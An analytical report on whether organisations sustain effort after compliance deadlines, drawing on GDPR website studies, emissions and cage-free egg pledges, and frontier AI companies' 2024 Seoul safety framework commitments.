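Companies that handle card payments are checked every year, so those that let their controls lapse soon have a reason to restore them. The GDPR gave companies a single date, 25 May 2018, followed by duties with no further deadline. If effort declines once a deadline has passed, the decline should be visible after that date.

Most of the evidence comes from websites, because anyone can use a browser to see which other companies a site contacts. These contacts are only a rough measure of the effort a company puts into privacy. The website studies did not measure staff hours, budgets or the state of internal records.

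### Two years of notice

Organisations had just over two years to prepare after the EU adopted the GDPR. Maximum fines for privacy violations had previously ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country, according to Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. Under the GDPR, fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is larger.

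Some of the preparation was a one-off job, such as finding out what personal data a company held and renegotiating its contracts with suppliers. Other duties began on the date and never end. Companies must:

- keep up-to-date records of how they use personal data
- assess the risks before using data in a way that could seriously affect people's rights, and review the assessment if the risks change
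- answer people who ask for a copy of their data, usually within a month
- report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of discovering it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk
- test regularly whether their security measures still work

Requests and breaches are triggers that start short deadlines of their own. The other duties depend more on a company's own routine.

Many companies started late. In *Missed Deadline*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, the lawyer Ann LaFrance said that clients had begun to focus on the GDPR only in the previous six months. In a 2017 survey of about 600 privacy professionals, only 40% expected to comply on time. The International Association of Privacy Professionals used the same survey to estimate that 500 of the world's largest companies would spend $7.8 billion on compliance, or about 0.03% of their revenue.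 This forecast covered spending on preparation, so it doesn't show whether companies kept the staff they hired.

Privacy policies show the same late rush. *We Value Your Privacy … Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2018) tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 EU countries, 6,759 sites in total. Archived copies showed that more than 60% of sites had not changed their policies in 2016 or 2017. Between January and June 2018, 72.6% of sites with a policy updated it, and half did so in the month before the deadline. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 updated them in the month after the deadline.

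The deadline led more sites to add a privacy policy. Of 1,281 sites with no policy in January, 350 had added one by the end of May. Only 10 sites removed a policy between May and October, mostly while redesigning their pages. But progress slowed sharply after May. The share of sites with a policy rose by 4.9 percentage points between January and the end of May, but only 0.9 between June and November. For notices about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, the increases were 16 points and 1.1 points.

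A policy stays on a website without further work, so its survival is weak evidence that a company is still meeting its ongoing duties. Encryption takes more upkeep, and it continued to spread. Degeling and colleagues found that the share of sites encrypting connections by default rose from 59.9% in December 2017 to 80.2% in November 2018. Around the deadline, between early May and June, it rose 3.9 points, compared with an average of 1.9 points a month. But encryption was already spreading before the deadline, so the GDPR may have contributed little to the later gains.

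### Outside vendors on 27,000 websites

Websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors, supply videos and connect to social media. When a page loads, the visitor's browser contacts each vendor's server and often sends an identifier, which the GDPR treats as personal data. The regulation requires companies to limit the personal data they use, and cutting vendors is one way to do that.

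Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018. They made their connection appear to come from France so that they would see what the sites showed people protected by the GDPR. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. Three quarters of that fall happened within two days of the deadline. By the end of the year, the average had returned to its old level.

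The recovery varied by type of vendor. The last column of this table shows how much of the original fall each type had regained by December.

| Type of vendor | Average per site before the date | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 | Share of the fall regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% | 74% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% | More than all |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% | 85% |
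| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% | 72% |
| Design optimisation | 0.22 | −10.5% | −2.7% | 74% |
| Security | 0.15 | −17.7% | +0.1% | All |

The GDPR almost certainly caused the initial fall. Nothing similar happened in the rest of 2018, and vendors of privacy compliance services were the only type to gain in the first week.

In August, Johnson and colleagues visited the sites from both France and the United States. They found 1.37 more vendors on average when visiting from the United States, and 3.57 more on sites with mostly non-EU audiences. They had not made American visits before the deadline, so some of the gap may predate it. Still, it suggests that the GDPR was limiting websites' use of vendors 11 weeks after the deadline, even though the average for European visitors was already recovering.

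### Why the number of vendors recovered

Websites may still have had about 0.4 fewer vendors on average at the end of 2018 than they would have had without the GDPR. They had been adding vendors for over a decade, and the average had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline. At that rate, it would have reached about 15 by the end of 2018, but it was about 14.6. The recovery in vendor numbers may therefore not be decay, even though it happened while the duty to limit personal data continued.

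This growth can't account for most of the recovery, however. The average rose by 1.95 vendors between June and December, and growth at 6% a year would have added only 0.43 in that time, about a fifth of the increase. On this estimate, the GDPR initially reduced the average by 2.1 vendors, and about four fifths of that reduction had been reversed by December.

The estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened without the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group of similar websites that the regulation did not affect. Foreign websites must follow the GDPR if they target people in the EU, and some websites also changed how they treated visitors from outside the EU. Peukert and colleagues found that requests to outside companies fell by 2.2% even among non-EU websites with non-EU audiences, which the regulation does not cover.

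Peukert and colleagues had better data on the earlier trend because they followed 110,706 websites for a year before the deadline and six months after it. Among EU websites with EU audiences, the number of outside web addresses contacted fell by 7.6% at the deadline, then began to rise again at roughly its old pace. This fits a single round of cuts followed by ordinary growth. If so, the cuts had a lasting effect, because each later total was lower than it would have been without them.

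The two studies probably differ partly because they observed different things. Peukert and colleagues used data from visits made from the United States and covered many less popular websites. Johnson and colleagues saw the pages that European visitors saw, so their study is better evidence of what happened to those visitors. But they had only one scan from before the deadline, so the study by Peukert and colleagues is better evidence of the underlying trend.

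Websites mostly added different vendors from the ones they had just dropped. Of the 91,004 links between websites and vendors that disappeared in the first week, only 32% had returned by the end of the year. Websites may have found vendors that handled data more carefully, or they may have wanted new services. Sending visitors' data to a different company does not necessarily protect them better.

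The strongest sign of decay in the website data is the recovery in vendors' cookies loaded without consent, because Dutch and Irish regulators said in 2019 and 2020 that loading such cookies before a visitor agrees breaks the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues recorded this recovery with software that never gave consent. Tools for requesting consent explained less than 2% of the recovery in vendors. Both findings count against the possibility that websites cut vendors in a hurry and restored them once they had a proper way to ask for consent.

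The studies disagree even on cookies. In Peukert and colleagues' data, the number of outside companies setting cookies on EU websites with EU audiences fell by 10.4% and did not resume its earlier growth. It fell again after October 2018, perhaps because Safari and Firefox had begun to block tracking cookies. Degeling and colleagues found no visible change in the number of cookies from outside companies between May and June, when the average site had about 5.4.

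Websites had a commercial reason to bring tracking back. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that advertising prices fall by half without cookies that identify visitors. Traffic was also falling. Miller, Schmitt and Skiera (2024) estimate in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* that the regulation had reduced weekly visits to the average website by 10% after 18 months. Websites that could afford to lose some revenue in May may have been less willing to lose it by December.

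### Answering requests for personal data

Access requests test a standing duty more directly than the number of vendors does, because someone has to deal with every request. In *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?*, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020) posed as ordinary users of phone apps between 2015 and 2019 and requested their personal data from the companies behind the apps. The companies fulfilled between 15% and 53% of requests. Their performance declined between the GDPR deadline and the end of the study, which surprised the researchers.

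The Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020) describes a study of 225 apps in which a fifth of the companies did not respond. Others gave misleading or even deceptive answers. During the study, 27% of the accounts the researchers had created disappeared, mostly without a proper explanation of what would happen to the data.

This result fits the definition of decay better than the vendor figures do, because the duty continued and the companies performed it less well after the date. The decline may have other causes. Publicity around the GDPR may have brought the companies more requests than they could handle, and some of the apps were on their way to closing. App makers are also a narrow group, so the result may not apply to banks or hospitals.

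Many companies had handled such requests badly before the GDPR. In *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure* (2016), two of the same researchers reported that only 22% of app companies answered a first request satisfactorily, and 43% did so after a second, more formal one. The figures for German companies were 44% and 74%. The researchers suggested that foreign companies had less to fear from a complaint to a German regulator.

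Kröger and colleagues saw improvements in some respects, but they expected poor results to continue for as long as companies took requests by email and processed them by hand. If they are right, a deadline for building an automatic system could have a more lasting effect than a deadline for answering requests properly, because a company that has the system needs less effort to keep answering them properly.

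Larger companies still had problems years later. Pöhn and Gruschka (2025), in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, examined how major online services handled access requests and compared responses from November 2018 and 2023. None of the services met every requirement. As with card security, meeting every requirement is a strict test, and a service that fails it may still give users most of what they ask for.

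Outsiders can't check the other standing duties by visiting a website or sending an email. Vendor counts could mislead too, because a company could cut half its vendors in May 2018 and then let its records and risk assessments go out of date, while another kept all its vendors and reviewed its safeguards every month. To find out whether companies kept up this internal work, researchers would need to see the records, or at least know how many people were still working on them.

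### Fines and the attention of regulators

Regulators could impose large fines once the deadline passed, but they rarely used this power against websites at first. According to Johnson and colleagues, the first precedent-setting fines on websites over cookies came in December 2020, two and a half years after the deadline. That month, the French regulator, CNIL, fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million.

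In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national regulators said they did not have enough people, money or technical equipment. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) reports that their budgets had grown since 2016, but many critics still thought them too small. Even before the deadline, LaFrance expected regulators to be satisfied with companies that had made a good-faith effort and planned to finish by the end of the year.

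A company that sees no fines may decide the risk is smaller than it had thought. Suppose a website expects a fine of €400,000 if a regulator acts against it, and using a certain vendor raises the yearly chance of this by 1 percentage point. The vendor then costs the website €4,000 a year in expected fines, so the website should drop the vendor if it brings in only €3,000 a year. After six months without fines, the managers might think the vendor adds only half a point. The expected cost would then fall to €2,000 a year, and bringing the vendor back would be profitable. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) describes companies making this kind of trade-off, with the fine as a "potential yet very unlikely" cost.

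An earlier draft of the vendor study, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), included a formal model of this. In the model, the expected fine is

0.04 × α × R

where R is the website's revenue and α is the chance of a fine as the website sees it. A fall in α makes vendors more profitable, so websites use more of them. The draft attributed part of the recovery in vendors to this. The 2022 version left out the model and treated the explanation as speculation, because the researchers couldn't observe what websites expected.

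The size of the fine seems to have mattered. It depends on worldwide revenue, so a website with few European visitors risks a large penalty for a small part of its business. Johnson and colleagues found that such websites cut more vendors than websites with mostly European visitors or those with no European visitors. Three months after the deadline, websites with up to 10% of their visitors from the EU had cut 2.8 vendors on average, compared with about 1 for those with none.

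It is less clear that regulators' attention determined which cuts lasted. Regulators watched advertising vendors most closely, and in December websites still used 6% fewer of them than before the deadline. But websites had also cut advertising vendors the most. These vendors regained 74% of what they had lost, about the same share as social media and design vendors, so closer attention did not obviously slow their recovery. Vendors of the types that stayed below their old level usually need to identify visitors, so the GDPR may have had a small lasting effect on tracking in general.

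Later events are better evidence that enforcement matters. Johnson and colleagues scanned websites again from January 2020 to June 2021 and found that vendor numbers were falling after many years of growth. The average number of vendors fell by 7% between August and October 2020, when the advertising industry introduced a new system for recording consent. CNIL then set a deadline of 1 April 2021 for websites to obtain explicit consent before loading cookies. In the four weeks around this date, the average fell from 12.3 to 11.8, and more than half of the drop came in a single week.

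By then, websites were using fewer vendors than at their lowest point in 2018. CNIL's deadline was more specific than the GDPR's, and it came after large fines. CNIL also issued about 70 formal notices or penalties over cookies between 2020 and July 2021. But browser makers were restricting tracking as well, which may have made some vendors less useful. The scans also ended less than three months after CNIL's deadline, whereas the number of vendors took about six months to recover in 2018.

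Regulators' budgets seem to matter most for duties that are hard to check. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance With Limited Enforceability*, studied the privacy policies of German firms. The GDPR requires a policy to contain certain information, which a regulator can easily verify, and to be easy to understand, which is more a matter of judgement. Firms disclosed more after the GDPR, but their policies did not become more readable. The underlying collection contains about 1.8 million policies from 311,539 firms between 2012 and 2021 (Gambato and Krämer, *Mannheim Privacy Policy Panel (MaPPP)*).

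German states have their own data protection authorities, so the researchers could compare them. Firms complied better with the readability rule where the authority had a larger budget, but budget size made no difference to how much they disclosed. In a companion chapter, Ganglmair and colleagues also found better readability in industries that regulators had previously examined closely. States with well-funded authorities may differ in other ways, so the budgets may not be the whole cause.

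The result fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that people neglect work that others can't easily measure. Firms added the required information whether or not their regulator was well funded, but the clarity of their writing seems to have depended on whether someone was likely to check. Records, risk assessments and reviews of safeguards are also difficult to judge from outside. To make compliance with these duties last, legislators probably need to fund inspections in the years after the start date, when companies and the public are less attentive.

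## Corporate pledges with a target year

A company that misses its own public pledge usually breaks no law, unlike one that breaches the GDPR, which risks a fine even if regulators seldom impose one. Companies have made such pledges about carbon emissions, the treatment of farm animals and, more recently, the safety of AI models. Many emissions targets were due in 2020 and many egg pledges in 2025, so researchers and campaigners can now count how many companies kept them.

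### Who decides what counts as success

Legislators who set a deadline choose the date, define compliance and usually give someone the power to check it. A company that makes a voluntary pledge can do all three itself. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from animal welfare campaigners, gives examples from ten companies that promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. The caterer Sodexo has since extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Aramark, another caterer, left eggs used as ingredients out of its promise. The hotel group IHG includes hotels that serve no eggs in the share it reports as "aligned" with its goal.

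The company also decides whether to announce the result. If it misses a voluntary target, it can delete the web page describing it, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers who miss the year-end date to publish a report that says so.

Outsiders influence the choice of date. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, more than 1,000 company pledges on cage-free eggs fell due in 2025, and companies made most of their pledges from 2015 onwards. That many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same year by working out how long their own suppliers would need. They probably chose 2025 because it was a round number that campaigners and competitors were already using.

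### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with emissions targets ending in 2020. The firms had reported their targets to CDP, which surveys companies about their effect on the climate. Together, the firms directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world's total.

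The researchers kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's emissions from either its own operations or the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

The study counted a target as met if the firm reported full progress or marked it as achieved, and as failed if the firm's final report showed a shortfall. A target "disappeared" if the firm stopped reporting on it before the final year without having met it. The study left out firms that had stopped answering CDP's survey altogether, so the firms whose targets disappeared were still answering questions about the climate.

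| Outcome | Firms | Share of all firms | Firms that issued a press release on the outcome | Firms whose outcome the media covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Of the 721 firms that reported an outcome, 88% reported meeting their targets, but that figure leaves out the firms that reported nothing. To find out how those firms had done, Jiang and colleagues examined the ones with absolute targets, which limit a firm's total emissions rather than its emissions per product or per dollar of sales. They compared these firms' 2020 emissions with the abandoned targets and found that 63.2% of the firms would have missed them.

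If the same share applied to all 320 firms, about 202 would have missed their targets. The overall failure rate would then be 28%, more than three times the rate that firms reported. These figures are rough because targets of other types may have turned out differently.

### Why targets disappeared

Some firms appear to have quietly dropped a target when they realised they would probably miss it. Others replaced theirs with a more ambitious target for a later year. Jiang and colleagues believe their sample contains both kinds of firm, but they couldn't establish each firm's reason.

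Replacing a target can signal more effort or less. Suppose a firm has promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2020, and in 2017 it replaces this with a promise of 50% by 2030. If it has already cut them by 18%, the new target probably commits it to more work than the old one. If it has cut them by only 5%, it has given itself another ten years before anyone can say it missed its target. The announcement could be identical in both cases, so the firm would also need to report its result against the old target to show which one applies.

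The evidence on how hard these firms were trying is mixed. Their yearly emissions cuts were not significantly different from those of firms that met their targets, which suggests that many were still trying to cut emissions. However, they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of these cases, since only 15% of the firms stopped reporting on their targets in 2020.

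Comparing industries by reported failures is also misleading, because the count leaves out firms that stopped reporting on their targets. Only two energy firms reported failure, but about 39% stopped reporting, the highest share of any industry.

In countries with general laws requiring companies to publish environmental information, 34% of firms had a target that disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that firms under more pressure to succeed may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly. Alternatively, firms in countries without such laws may have overstated their success. Laws that require firms to publish their emissions don't necessarily require them to report what happened to past targets.

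Organisations can also announce a new pledge before the results of the old one are known. The Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British charity, coordinates plastic packaging pledges for 2025 by companies that account for 20% of the world's production. Packaging Dive reports that the foundation introduced an agenda for 2030 in the same month as a progress report showing that companies were still short of their 2025 targets. That report used data from 2024, and the foundation said the final results would follow a year later. Setting the next goal early avoids a gap in the work, but it also means companies are promoting new targets when the old results come out.

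### Rewards for promising and costs of failing

Jiang and colleagues looked for penalties for missing targets. Share prices and trading did not change significantly when results became public. Compared with firms that met their targets, the 88 that failed saw no significant increase in environmental proposals from shareholders, no worse media sentiment, and no lower environmental scores from two rating agencies. However, firms that missed unambitious targets did receive lower scores from one of the agencies, MSCI.

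With only 88 failures, the tests could have missed a small penalty. But most people would not have known about the failures, since the media covered only three of these firms. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the firms, but only 26 acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missed".

The media covered the target announcements of 89 firms but the outcomes of only 51. After the announcements, long-term media sentiment and the scores from both rating agencies improved significantly, though share prices again did not. A firm could therefore improve its reputation by announcing a target and keep that reputation after missing the target.

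The three failures that reached the news were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, all of which had stated the failure explicitly in their own reports. In the days around the news articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by about 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, after allowing for the wider market. Both companies then received environmental proposals from shareholders. Two companies are too few to show that the articles caused this, especially as large companies attract attention for many reasons.

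These cases suggest why a firm might keep quiet. Suppose finishing the work costs 10 units and bad publicity costs 100. Of the 16 firms that stated their failure plainly, 3 received coverage. At those odds, a firm that would admit its failure faces an expected cost of about 19 units if it doesn't finish the work, so it does better to finish. None of the other failed firms received coverage, and neither did any of the 320 whose targets disappeared. A firm that expects its silence to go unnoticed too can save 10 units by leaving the work unfinished.

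Penalising only the firms that admit failure also discourages firms from sharing useful information. FedEx explained that it couldn't obtain enough low-carbon aviation fuel, and several trade publications then examined the shortage. Other companies could use this information to set more realistic targets.

### Most firms still met their targets

At least 61% of the firms reported success, although failure had almost no visible consequences. This suggests that a date can have an effect even without a penalty. Managers may have cared about keeping their word, or the promise may have helped them get a budget. The work could also pay for itself, as saving energy often does.

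Jiang and colleagues found that firms that missed their targets had made significantly smaller emissions cuts through changes such as better energy efficiency and renewable power. Factory closures during the pandemic therefore don't fully explain why other firms succeeded. The firms that failed had not simply set harder targets, since ambition was unrelated to failure.

The effect of the dates themselves is less clear. Firms chose whether to set a target, and those with 2020 targets already performed better environmentally than others in CDP's survey. Some may have promised cuts they were going to make anyway. Firms also reported their own results, and a firm counted as a success if it met one target, even if another disappeared. A fair test would need a comparison with similar firms that planned the same cuts but announced no date.

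Pledges made later may be less reliable. Firms that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental performance. The researchers think some of these firms may have noticed that nobody was checking and made promises they did not intend to keep. But the most committed firms would probably have set targets first anyway.

### Cage-free eggs by 2025

Compassion in World Farming, an animal welfare charity, tracks large food companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, relying on what the companies publish. Its latest EggTrack report covers 415 pledges due in 2025. According to British Baker, companies had fulfilled 198 of them (48%). For 63 of the 217 unmet pledges (about 29%), at least 75% of the eggs were cage-free.

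Foodservice Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked* describes how companies changed their promises, but its figures are for all 852 pledges in the report, including those due in other years:

- companies postponed 61 pledges, and published a revised timeline for only 21 of these
- they removed the date from 29 but kept the promise
- they withdrew 50 completely

These changes affected 140 pledges. Even if all 140 had been due in 2025, at least 77 of the 217 unmet pledges would have passed their date with no announced change.

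Shortfalls vary widely in size. British Baker reports that Puratos, a supplier of bakery ingredients, promised in 2020 to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by the end of 2025, but had reached 35%. It has moved the deadline to the end of 2030 and left South America out of the new promise. Puratos blamed bird flu outbreaks, shortages in some regions and customers unwilling to pay more.

The 48% understates the average company's progress. Across all pledges with published progress, the average share of cage-free eggs rose from 75% in 2023 to 85%. But this average leaves out companies that publish nothing. In the 2023 report, Compassion in World Farming had progress figures for only 56% of its 88 worldwide pledges, with an average of 64%. If the companies behind the other pledges had bought no cage-free eggs, the average across all 88 would have been 36%, and if they had bought only cage-free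 eggs, it would have been 80%.

Much of the unfinished work is in Asia. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7%. It has said it will end its worldwide commitment. At IHG, 99.2% of American hotels met the company's definition in 2025, while none did in Greater China. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most companies have not delivered what they promised there.

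Kraft Heinz, which had admitted missing its emissions target, fulfilled its American egg pledge by 2023. In September 2026, it issued a policy committing it to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Elsewhere, it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability" of such eggs. Narrowing a pledge lets a company describe the narrower pledge as complete.

Supply in Asia is a real difficulty, as the campaigners accept, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. LiveNews.co.nz reports that the hotels Hilton manages in the Philippines use only cage-free eggs, and that the figure is above 95% at those in Malaysia and Thailand. Hotels may find this easier than food manufacturers, which buy liquid and dried eggs through longer supply chains. Even in Britain and Ireland, 99% of Sodexo's shell eggs are cage-free, but only 59% of its processed eggs are.

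Campaign groups monitor egg pledges. Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*, presents a "Hall of Shame" compiled by one such group, The Humane League. It includes Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, which the group says removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed the 2025 date. In June 2026, the group stepped up a national campaign against the American supermarket chain Harris Teeter (*Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign*, 2026). Campaigners can impose some of the penalty that the law doesn't, although they have to choose which companies to pursue.

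This pressure can continue after the deadline. By July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of egg pledges due in 2024 or earlier, compared with 89% a year before, according to The Humane League. The two figures may not cover exactly the same pledges, and both are based on the number of companies, not hens. Still, they suggest that some of the companies that missed the 2025 deadline will fulfil their pledges late.

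The egg pledges required a complete change of supply, so a company that has replaced 95% of its caged eggs has still missed its pledge. The average emissions target required a cut of about a quarter. The lower rate for egg pledges, 48% against 61% for emissions targets, therefore does not show that campaigns work less well than the weak scrutiny that emissions targets receive.

### Outcomes and effort

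A company can meet a pledge with little effort of its own. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded farm animal campaigns, suggests that American progress on eggs may be due mainly to laws in seven states that ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. A supermarket in one of those states would have switched to cage-free eggs even without a pledge. IHG's figures also include hotels in places where the law already applies.

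Other companies work hard and miss their targets, or do useful work that the pledge doesn't measure. Puratos says it helped its customers avoid using about 783 million eggs in 2025 by selling them substitutes. If that is right, the company reduced the number of hens in cages without raising its cage-free percentage. Puratos earns money from those substitutes, so it had a reason to prefer this approach and publicise it.

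Equipment purchases are a better sign of effort because they commit money for years. Open Philanthropy reports that almost all the hen-housing makers it asked at a large American trade show had stopped selling new cages in North America and Europe. A farmer who has built a cage-free barn has little reason to return to cages when a pledge expires. By contrast, a company that meets its emissions target by buying renewable power has to keep buying it.

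Promises get more publicity than results, which suggests that a date without a penalty draws attention to the announcement. But press coverage is only a rough guide to what happens inside a company. A firm could issue one press release and then spend five years rebuilding its factories. Measuring how companies divide their effort would require data on budgets or staff hours, which neither Jiang and colleagues nor Compassion in World Farming collected.

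For the same reason, their findings can't show displacement. Neither examined whether firms neglected water pollution, workplace safety or other duties while they worked on the dated target. New Food describes a benchmark in which 71% of companies that use eggs reported progress on cages, up from 67% in 2024, while nearly 90% of companies remained in the two lowest grades for their effect on animals. Companies may have concentrated on eggs and ignored other animals, or they may never have done much for animals.

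KFC's European business and The Restaurant Group, a British chain operator, both completed their move to cage-free eggs. According to British Baker, both also left the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge to stop using fast-growing breeds for meat. Cost and practicality are likelier reasons for leaving than a shortage of staff due to the work on eggs. KFC in Europe had finished that work by 2023, which should have left it with more time and money for the chicken pledge, and the industry group that the companies joined instead says that slower-growing breeds cause problems elsewhere in the supply chain.

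## Dated safety promises by frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies have also made pledges with target dates, some of them to governments. In May 2024, the sixteen companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Four more companies joined them later. Publication dates are public, so they provide good evidence on whether companies bunched their publications around the deadline. There is little evidence on whether the frameworks displaced other work, because the companies don't disclose how many people wrote each one or what those people would otherwise have done.

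### Six frameworks in nine days

For *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version of the frameworks, mostly from the companies' own pages. The table combines the dates of those versions with scores from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which marked the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

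| Company | First framework | Later versions by September 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | 8 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 1 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 3 | 20% |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 1 | 10% |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | 0 | 11% |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 1 | 21% |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 0 | 24% |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | 1 | 18% |
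| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | 0 | 18% |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | 4 | 16% |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 0 | 8% |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | 0 | 16% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the original 16 companies made the promise, so only the other 13 had to write one. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted only four companies with a framework. It apparently did not count the document from Naver, a South Korean internet company.

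Eight companies published their first frameworks in the 266 days between the Seoul announcement and the end of the Paris summit. Six of them did so in the last nine days, compared with about 0.3 if the eight had been spread evenly. No company had published a first framework in the seven months before that, after Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published its own in July 2024. Google DeepMind also issued the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025.

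The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Zhu's dates place all of that growth between 3 and 17 February.

The deadline clearly determined when these companies published, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI might have produced frameworks within a year or so anyway, because laws in California and the European Union later gave large developers another reason to write them. In that case, the deadline brought publication forward by some months, which could still matter in a field that changes so quickly.

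### Companies that missed the date

Six of the original sixteen did not publish the kind of framework they had promised: IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. Shortly after the deadline, METR (2025) said they had published similar documents in response to Seoul. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a later list, explains that IBM only summarised its existing practices, without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

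Of the four companies that joined later, Magic already had a framework, NVIDIA published one six days after the summit, and 01.AI and Minimax published none. NVIDIA had a reasonable excuse for the delay, since the British government added the later signatories to its list only on 7 February. Counts of the missing frameworks differ because of the borderline cases. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that failed to publish, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories.

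No other company appears to have published a framework since NVIDIA did. Zhu still found only twelve companies with frameworks in September 2026, 19 months later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, confirms that Mistral and Z.ai had no published framework in mid-2026. Companies that missed their cage-free egg deadlines often finished late, but campaigners kept pressing them. The Seoul promise set no new date for companies that missed the first. Some of those companies may also have stopped building models advanced enough to need a framework.

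### Whether haste made the frameworks worse

The frameworks' median score was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so better frameworks were possible even by the industry's own standards. But the criteria are deliberately ambitious, because they measure a young industry against others with decades of experience.

The scores don't suggest that last-minute frameworks were worse. The six that appeared between 3 and 11 February averaged 17.5%, compared with 10.5% for Naver's and Magic's, which came out at least seven months before the summit. The three companies with frameworks before Seoul averaged 29%, but those companies had had more time to improve them, because Stelling and colleagues scored the versions in force in 2025. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42, a United Arab Emirates company,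 write its framework. Without G42, the last-minute average is 16.2%.

These averages cover too few companies to rule out an effect of haste. The clearest sign of haste is that xAI published its framework as a draft on the first day of the summit and didn't replace it with a final version until August.

Eight days after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors technology companies, reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and none higher than a B-. Ten of the sixteen had published a framework by then, so at least four must have met the deadline with a document that the group considered incomplete.

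The Seoul text required companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below them. METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that, of the nine with capability thresholds, only six also set conditions for halting both deployment and development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Three of these companies had published in the final nine days before the deadline.

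### The duties that had no date

Publishing a framework was the only part of the Seoul promise with a deadline. AGORA's copy of the text also lists several standing duties. Besides investing in their safety work and assigning enough resources to it, the companies must:

- assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment
- keep reviewing their internal governance
- tell the public how they are carrying out their commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive information
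- explain publicly, with reasons, any change in their approach

Outsiders know much less about these duties than about the publication dates. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed Anthropic and xAI as having put most of their frameworks into practice by late 2025, based on the companies' own survey answers. It listed OpenAI as still doing so, and Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear. The list also credits Z.ai with a published framework, but according to the institute's 2026 index Z.ai has none, so other entries may also be wrong.

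xAI's answer is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Stelling and colleagues note that the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although its framework promised to share such results. In 2026, the institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that linked a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

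Other voluntary promises show the same difficulty. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023, based on what they had disclosed. The average score was 52% overall, but only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. A company with strong security could still score badly if it withheld details that might help an attacker.

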